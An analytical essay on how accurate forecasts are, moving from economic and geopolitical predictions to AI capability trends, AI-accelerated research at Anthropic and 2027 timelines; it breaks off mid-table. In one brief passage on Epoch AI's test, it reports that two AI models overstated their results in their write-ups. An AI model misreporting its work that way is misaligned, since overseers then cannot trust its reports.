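Many economists expected a recession in the United States in 2023, and their forecast failed in a different way. They reasoned that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to fight inflation, and that higher rates would reduce spending, raise unemployment and lead to a recession, as in the 1970s. Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023) reports that Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 100% in October 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that 58% of business economists in a December 2022 poll thought a recession in 2023 more likely than not. Participants in the Philadelphia Fed's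 *Livingston Survey* (2022) expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 1% in the second half of the year.

The Federal Reserve did raise rates, which hurt the property market and exposed weaknesses at some banks. But most people kept their jobs and went on spending, so the chain of predictions failed at the step from higher rates to higher unemployment. At the start of 2023, the average growth forecast for the year was 0.3% in the Blue Chip survey, a regular poll of professional forecasters (St. Louis Fed, 2023). By November, forecasters expected 2.4% (GlobeSt, 2023).

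Some people who worried about a recession were more wrong than others. Forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) expected growth of 0.7% in 2023 and put the risk of a contraction at between 44% and 49% in each quarter. A 47% forecast of a contraction gets a Brier penalty of 0.22 if the economy grows that quarter, compared with 1 for a 100% forecast of a recession that never comes.

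Growth beat expectations again in 2024. Forecasters had predicted 1.3%, but by the end of the year growth was heading for about 2.7%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024). The forecasts missed by about 2.1 points in 2023 and 1.4 in 2024, compared with an average of 1.0 point over the previous 30 years. In December 2025, Gascon described that year's forecasts as "rather accurate" in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*. One good year is weak evidence that forecasters have improved, since they usually do well when nothing unusual happens.

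### Quantities that move slowly

Growth rates are hard to predict partly because each year's rate depends little on the previous year's, whereas most of a population carries over from one year to the next. In 1980, forecasters expected the world's population to rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The United Nations now estimates that it was a little over 6.1 billion in 2000, so the forecast was about 3% too high after 20 years. More than half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

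The political scientist Paul Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, nevertheless calls population growth over several decades notoriously difficult to forecast. Growth can be hard to forecast even when the total is not. The forecast from 1980 overestimated the increase by about a tenth, which makes only a small difference to the total. But a government planning new schools needs to know the number of births, which is the uncertain part.

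The population forecast comes from *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He used it as an example of a precise forecast and did not choose it for its accuracy, but one success still proves little. Muehlhauser wanted a systematic record and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasts. Many were too vague to score. Others were precise, but nobody had collected the data needed to score them, or the available sources disagreed. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had little reason to care about accuracy, since nobody planned to check. There was usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

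The scoring can go wrong too. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, and most people would call that forecast decent for one made 12 years ahead. But a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy marked it as incorrect, because the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

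Muehlhauser's difficulty in finding good evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails, and some shorter records are mildly encouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a long study of expert political forecasts, has said that accuracy declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The experts' probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 for those mostly three to five years ahead. Their score for telling likely events from unlikely ones worsened more, from 0.027 to 0.021.

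In a later tournament, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed, but superforecasters were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best long-range evidence comes from a small side project of Tetlock's. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm this with a test explosion. The other, asked only in 1997, covered 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

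The researchers chose things that change slowly but do sometimes change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The researchers counted forecasters as specialists if the topic was a large part of their professional work, and called the others, who were also well educated, generalists.

To measure how well people separated the changes from the non-changes, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, used the *area under the curve*, or AUC. Imagine picking at random one case in which the event happened and one in which it did not. AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave the higher probability to the case in which it happened, with ties counting as half:

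$$\text{AUC} = P(p_{\text{event}} > p_{\text{no event}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{event}} = p_{\text{no event}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Both groups therefore did better on questions about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead than anyone did on questions about borders 5 years ahead, so the kind of question mattered more than the extra 20 years.

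AUC measures only how well forecasters rank cases, so halving all their probabilities would leave it unchanged. The Brier score is sensitive to such changes, and the nuclear specialists did better on it too, averaging 0.034 across the three horizons compared with 0.057 for the generalists (lower is better). At 10 and 25 years, the specialists clearly beat both a no-change forecast and a forecast equal to the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful.

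Tetlock and colleagues summarise one explanation, which the political scientist Daniel Treisman gave in his comments on the study. Nuclear weapons have a fairly short list of requirements, including the technology, the money and a willing government, while borders can change for many reasons that differ from place to place. Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everybody knows them. He also argues that the long run can be easier to predict than the short run, citing the effect of economic development on democracy.

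A long chain isn't always hard to forecast. Building a nuclear bomb takes many steps, but a specialist can see how many of them a country has completed. Specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three countries that became declared nuclear powers, average 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75%, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%.

The evidence is still thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. The 25-year nuclear results include just five positive outcomes, which come from three countries because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they picked fairly easy questions and that the period was calm.

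The Iran question shows how much the results depended on which questions were selected. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and it did not become one. The researchers say that expertise would have had close to zero value if every question had been as difficult. But their main comparison, between specialists and generalists, changed little when they rescored the forecasts against some alternative histories. The specialists' lead grew slightly when the researchers assumed Iran had acquired the bomb, and shrank slightly when they assumed nuclear weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

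Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to judge. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the ranking would have reversed. A single period without a disaster can't show which group better estimated the risk.

Poast's more basic objection is that scoring simple yes-or-no answers is a mistake, because good theories of politics produce conditional forecasts. He cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to war and instability. The forecast assumed that NATO, the Western military alliance, would dissolve, but NATO grew instead. Poast considers the prediction rather accurate if one includes the condition. That seems too generous, since nobody knows what would have happened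 if NATO had dissolved. But Tetlock and colleagues accept his broader point that a government would learn more from knowing what could raise or lower Iran's chance of getting a bomb than from knowing the chance alone.

### Looking up a new claim

A forecaster with a new claim about AI should first identify what kind of quantity it predicts. For a level that carries over from year to year, such as a population or the number of people in a profession, the last value and its trend are a good starting point for several years ahead. For a growth rate, the long-run average is hard to beat beyond about a year. For an event, the starting point is a base rate, which specialists may improve on if the event has a few visible requirements.

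The horizon needs some care. Part of the period may already be over, as with annual inflation. It also matters whether the claim says that something will be true *in* a certain year or will happen *by* then. A longer horizon usually makes the first kind of claim less certain, but it gives an event more chances to happen. If an event has a constant and independent chance $f$ each year, its chance over $T$ years is

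$$1-(1-f)^T$$

so a 1% annual risk becomes 22% over 25 years. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years mostly raised their estimates too little for the longer periods.

One way to check whether the claim requires a turning point is to see how far it departs from what the simple rule predicts. For US labour force participation to fall below 60% by 2030, it would have to drop more than twice as far as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected without any special assumption about AI. The claim that the number of lawyers will fall by a tenth departs even further from the usual course, since forecasters on Metaculus expected almost no change.

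AI may change the economy so much that its past behaviour is no guide, but assuming so adds another link to the chain of guesses, and that link needs its own evidence. Output fell in 12% of the years that An and colleagues studied, and forecasters predicted almost none of those falls a year ahead. Any claim about jobs in 2030 therefore has to allow for an ordinary recession before then, whether or not economists are predicting one now.

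None of these records closely matches the claim that AI models will score higher on software tasks in 2027. Test scores follow a technical trend, so past forecasts of technology are a better comparison.

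## Extending technical trends, and the case of AI that speeds up AI research

The simplest way to forecast a technology is *trend extrapolation*, which assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. Trends can stop, but researchers can check old data to see how often the method failed and by how much, so forecasters can at least know how large its errors usually are.

### How far a trend can carry a forecast

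Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the rule on the costs of 53 technologies, from computer memory and DNA sequencing to polyester and Japanese beer. They treat cost as a *random walk with drift*. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. Because $y$ is a logarithm, a constant drift means the cost falls by the same percentage every year, which is a general form of Moore's law.

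Shocks are permanent in this model. If a new factory process makes memory 30% cheaper than the trend implied, the forecaster expects next year's decline to start from the new price and doesn't expect a return to the old trend. So the forecaster starts with the latest value and adds the average yearly change over the past $m$ years, once for each of the $\tau$ years ahead.

Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year, and after $\tau$ years their variances add up to $\sigma^2\tau$. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only $m$ noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. That mistake repeats every year, and after $\tau$ years it contributes $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. Together:

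$$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

With five years of data, this comes to $1.2\sigma^2$ one year ahead, $10\sigma^2$ five years ahead and $30\sigma^2$ ten years ahead. Thirty years of data would cut the ten-year figure to about $13\sigma^2$. (A forecaster who also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same data should expect larger errors still, by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$ in the variance, which is 2 when $m$ is 5.)

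In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of computer memory fell by about 36% a year (0.45 in logarithms), with a $\sigma$ of 0.38. A forecaster with five years of such data would expect the price to fall to about a tenth of its current level over the next five years, with a typical error of a factor of 3.3 in either direction. That is a poor forecast of the price but a decent forecast of its direction, because even a price 3.3 times higher than expected would be only about a third of the current one.

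The formula makes this general. Dividing the expected change by its typical error gives

$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1+\tau/m}}$$

which rises with $\tau$ towards a ceiling of $|\mu|\sqrt{m}/\sigma$. As the horizon lengthens, the forecaster becomes surer which way the quantity will have moved and less sure where it will be. The claim that AI models will score higher on software tasks in 2027 benefits from this. A claim that they will reach a certain level by a certain date does not.

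Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from each possible past date, using only the five preceding yearly changes to predict every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, which are much weaker evidence than that many independent forecasts would be, because they reuse the same years of the same 53 technologies. After they adjusted for horizon, volatility, and the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the last, the errors of very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

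The choice of technologies also makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Nobody in 1970 could have known that its costs would not clearly fall, and expert forecasts of those costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. So the test shows how trends behave in technologies that did keep improving, and a forecaster still has to judge whether a new technology will.

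Adding a cause to a trend doesn't necessarily make its forecasts much more accurate. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from the total amount produced so far, rather than from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds Wright's law only slightly more accurate. Their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

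A trend deserves most trust when its record is at least as long as the period being forecast and its unit has kept the same meaning throughout. Knowing what has driven the change and whether that can continue also helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies computing power, capital investment and scaling laws (regular relations between a model's computing budget and its performance) as the inputs that have real predictive value in AI forecasts. The AI measures that get the most attention are weaker on all these criteria.

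### Task time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls off, and $H$ is the task time horizon. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is shorter than $H$ by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$.

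In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extending the original trend over those 20 months gives a horizon of about 7 hours, just over a quarter of the highest reported figure. Part of the difference may come from changes METR made to its tasks in between.

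The same choice of slope faces anyone who forecasts from here:

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1 |
| November 2027 | about 270 hours | about 90 hours | 3 |
| November 2028 | about 2,700 hours | about 290 hours | 9 |

The forecasts for 2028 are about 16 months and about 7 weeks of working time. They differ ninefold, although both extrapolate from a measured trend and have a causal depth of about one.

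There is an argument for each slope. The faster one describes the recent past, and under a random walk with drift the latest values matter most. But its record goes back only to about 2024, so by the formula above, half the error variance of a forecast three years ahead would come from uncertainty about the drift. Some of the speed may also be temporary. Developers increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning from a small base, and once it takes up a large share of their total, it can grow only as fast as the total.

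Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Across their data, $\sigma$ was roughly $0.02 + 0.76|\mu|$. The fastest-improving technology in their sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year in logarithms. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task time horizons grow by 2.3 a year on the same scale. That is far faster than anything in their sample, so we should not expect small forecast errors.

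The individual measurements are also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at the fast rate, horizons would take more than a year to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

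In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of less than about 40 hours. By March she thought that forecast was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to it, but that figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so we can't tell from it whether she was right in January or in March.

To predict the date of a milestone from the trend, a forecaster must also choose the horizon that counts as reaching it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took one-month tasks at 80% reliability as the point where AI research might start to speed up a lot. With a doubling time of 170 days, that point was four years away. The same calculation with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about two and a half years.

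The AI Futures Project had the same trouble with its *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. These changes, along with some new data, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and looked for other measures to anchor their model.

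### Index scores and pretraining loss

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test, and it can still measure progress after models master one benchmark. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to its newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, the record rose from 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to 174 in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

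Extending the 14-point trend gives a score of 188 in November 2027, and doubling the rate gives 202. That difference is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same warming. If so, ability could be accelerating while the index rises in a straight line, and a bend in the line could come from the way the index combines its tests. We could still forecast the score, but forecasting that some score will be enough to replace a researcher would require somebody to show what that score corresponds to.

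Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the test. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that it ran without external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

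*Pretraining loss* is closer to the machinery. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text before seeing it. Under a standard scaling law, the loss depends on the computing power $C$ used in training as

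$$L = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

so if $C$ doubles at regular intervals, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same fraction each time. Each improvement is then smaller than the one before.

OpenAI's record shows the opposite. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published the loss of its base models on the company's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the formula, steady growth in computing power can't produce this acceleration, so something else must have changed, such as the algorithms or the training data.

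This is strong evidence that something improved, and it doesn't depend on human completion times or the choice of test questions. It is a weaker basis for forecasting, because the fast period has lasted less than a year at one company. Averaging over that period gives a slope seven times steeper than averaging over the four years before it. OpenAI thought AI could conceivably bring a sudden surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

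### The claim about 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 combines several of these trends. Its milestone is a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, Lifland and colleagues' term for AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers. The claim that this AI will arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, depends on a chain of about four links.

1. AI is already speeding up research at a leading developer, and the measured speed-up isn't mostly a quirk of the tests or a one-off jump.
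2. The faster pace lasts through most of 2027.
3. Progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run.
4. AI becomes good enough at every part of the job that the company would lose nothing without its human researchers.

The claim concerns only what a company would prefer, not whether it dismisses its researchers, so it avoids the adoption steps that make claims about jobs so long. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027, which extends the third and fourth links to the whole economy.

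They reach their dates by several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
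| Keep only those runs of the full AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods rely on the same few sources. Most use METR's assessment of Anthropic, Anthropic's own figures, or both. If those are wrong, several dates in the table shift together.

The last method keeps only the runs that match the unexpectedly large speed-up, so it forecasts from a small and unusual part of the model's range. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and look for the model's mistakes. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted arrival became later.

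However, progress has been slower on average than the group predicted in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025, progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. METR's assessment then implied that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the 75% figure is an average across many measures, while METR's assessment concerns one company's recent speed.

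### How much AI speeds up research now

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

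Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is just catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This partly answers a worry that Benjamin Todd raised earlier, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* After Anthropic released its Mythos model, he warned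 that one striking model might reflect an unusually large jump in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. METR did use its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

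Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed it. Four days later the company agreed, but said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

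Direct measurements of researchers' productivity would help, but have become harder to make. METR used to run experiments in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still take part are probably the ones AI helps least, so the experiment underestimates AI's effect on productivity. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

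Another approach starts from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to fill a fraction $c$ of a researcher's time and AI makes it $s$ times faster. If the rest of the work must grow in step with the code, the researcher's total output rises by

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}$$

With $c$ at one half, this stays below 2 however fast coding becomes. Under that assumption, code output couldn't rise eightfold either. Kwa (2026) therefore infers that researchers found ways to substitute code for other work and that their effective output has more than doubled.

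The inference holds only if each line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. A commenter on Kwa's note describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If that is typical, much of the extra code has little value.

People also mean different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour acceleration as AI helping as much as if every technical employee, without AI, did four hours' work in each hour, and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic was getting that much. Faster labour doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power contribute equally, with progress proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute}}$, METR's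 estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress requires a 2.9-fold increase in labour. So either labour matters more than this formula assumes, or AI is helping as much as a nearly threefold increase in labour would, or METR's estimate is too high.

### From faster research to better ideas

Epoch AI tested something closer to the last two links in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results show little about invention.

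This is consistent with METR's assessment, because a company can make progress twice as fast with AI that has no good ideas, as long as people supply the ideas and AI runs the experiments. METR measured people and AI working together, while Epoch AI tested models on their own. A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to work without those people, so Epoch AI's test is more relevant to that claim. However, the test covers only one problem, and both companies have released stronger models since.

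Results from METR's November tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the third link depends as much on how fast models improve as on whether they can do such tasks at all.

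*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of task time horizons derived from Epoch index scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about real work by their own staff. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the milestone by about 18 months, or five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If the two trends keep these different slopes, the delay will keep growing too.

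### What a feedback loop does to a forecast

Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for a badly estimated drift but assumes that the true drift stays the same. When AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the drift changes as the technology improves.

A small model is enough to see what follows. Measure progress $x$ in *old-pace years*, where one unit is the progress that a year used to bring before the acceleration. Let the current speed be $s_0$, and let each further unit multiply the speed by $e^b$:

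$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s_0 e^{bx}, \qquad x(t) = -\frac{1}{b}\ln(1 - b s_0 t)$$

If $b$ is zero, progress continues at its present speed. If $b$ is negative, ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and research slows down. If $b$ is positive, the speed becomes infinite at $t = 1/(bs_0)$. Nothing real does that, so it marks the point by which some limit that the model leaves out must have taken over. With $s_0$ at 1.7:

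| Change in speed per old-pace year of progress | Time to gain 5 old-pace years | Time to gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% slower ($b=-0.2$) | 5.1 years | 18.8 years |
| No change ($b=0$) | 2.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 22% faster ($b=0.2$) | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 49% faster ($b=0.4$) | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |

All four rows start from the same present speed, so a forecaster can't distinguish them by measuring that speed alone. The forecaster also has to know how the speed is changing, which is much harder to measure.

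The figures that Lifland and colleagues use show how little evidence there is. If the speed-up from AI rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, $b$ is about 0.48, and the model's speed becomes infinite after about 15 months. If the November figure was really 1.3, $b$ is about 0.13 and that point is six years away. METR's analysis allows both November figures. Cotra writes that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds, and this conclusion depends mostly on that condition.

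The claim about 2027 depends less on the loop than do the forecasts that AI will beat experts at everything soon afterwards, which require it. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line already gives a date in 2027 without any further acceleration. This assumes that the present pace holds and that research taste does grow in a straight line.

Computing power is one of several limits that could break it. Forecasters often track *effective compute*, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as how many times more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model if it had kept using the older algorithms. Doubling computing power and halving the amount the algorithms need would raise effective compute fourfold. If growth in computing power slows, algorithms must improve faster to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. Lifland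 and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and the human research workforce to slow, and adjusted their own dates to account for it.

The part of the job that AI does worst also limits the speed-up. If AI does half the work almost instantly, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, and at nine-tenths the limit rises to ten times. This makes the third link decisive, since poor judgement about which experiments to run could hold everything else back. Progress could also look sudden, because removing the last bottleneck raises the limit the most.

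Governments or companies could also slow the work on purpose, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an otherwise alarmed summary. METR, whose staff had unusual access, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against a bottleneck, but one in judgement might not show while people still supply the judgement.

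On this evidence, AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research, and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility. That date is uncertain because it depends on a speed-up measured over about a year at one company, and on models gaining research skills they had not shown when Epoch AI tested them.

### What expert panels expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters for predictions about AI. Its fourth survey, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored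 33%.

The miss was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The previous four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. But a five-year forecast that comes true within weeks is still clearly wrong. The same institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Simple trend rules have often done better than people on such questions.

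The experts also disagreed widely, and a median hides that. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

The panel's forecasts for the inputs to research stayed closer to the usual trend. The median expert expected large data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Better chips will get more computation from each gigawatt, and a developer can devote a larger share of that computation to research, but growth in electrical capacity at that rate would not sustain a rapid feedback loop on its own.

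The panel also doubted that very small companies would soon become very valuable. The median forecaster in every group gave a 5% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least three firms with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Such firms might not exist in 2027 even if superhuman AI researchers did, because investors, customers and founders would all have to act within months. But the panel made these forecasts before the acceleration that METR measured, and since they underestimated the next month's test scores, they may have underestimated this too.

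## Comparing forecasts of AI ability with forecasts of its consequences

If each extra link in a chain of guesses makes a prediction more fragile, AI forecasts should get less accurate as they move from test scores to sales, public opinion and jobs. By late 2026, enough of these forecasts had reached their target dates to check this. The fairest comparison uses people who forecast both AI's abilities and its consequences at the same time and for the same date, because neither their skill nor the time horizon can then explain why one kind of forecast was more accurate.

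### The same people on scores, sales and opinion

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited its readers to make forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 did. They were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, most had some experience in AI but few had more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

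They forecast five benchmark scores, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem. The revenue is annualised, meaning one month's revenue times twelve.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ predicted change | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
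| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
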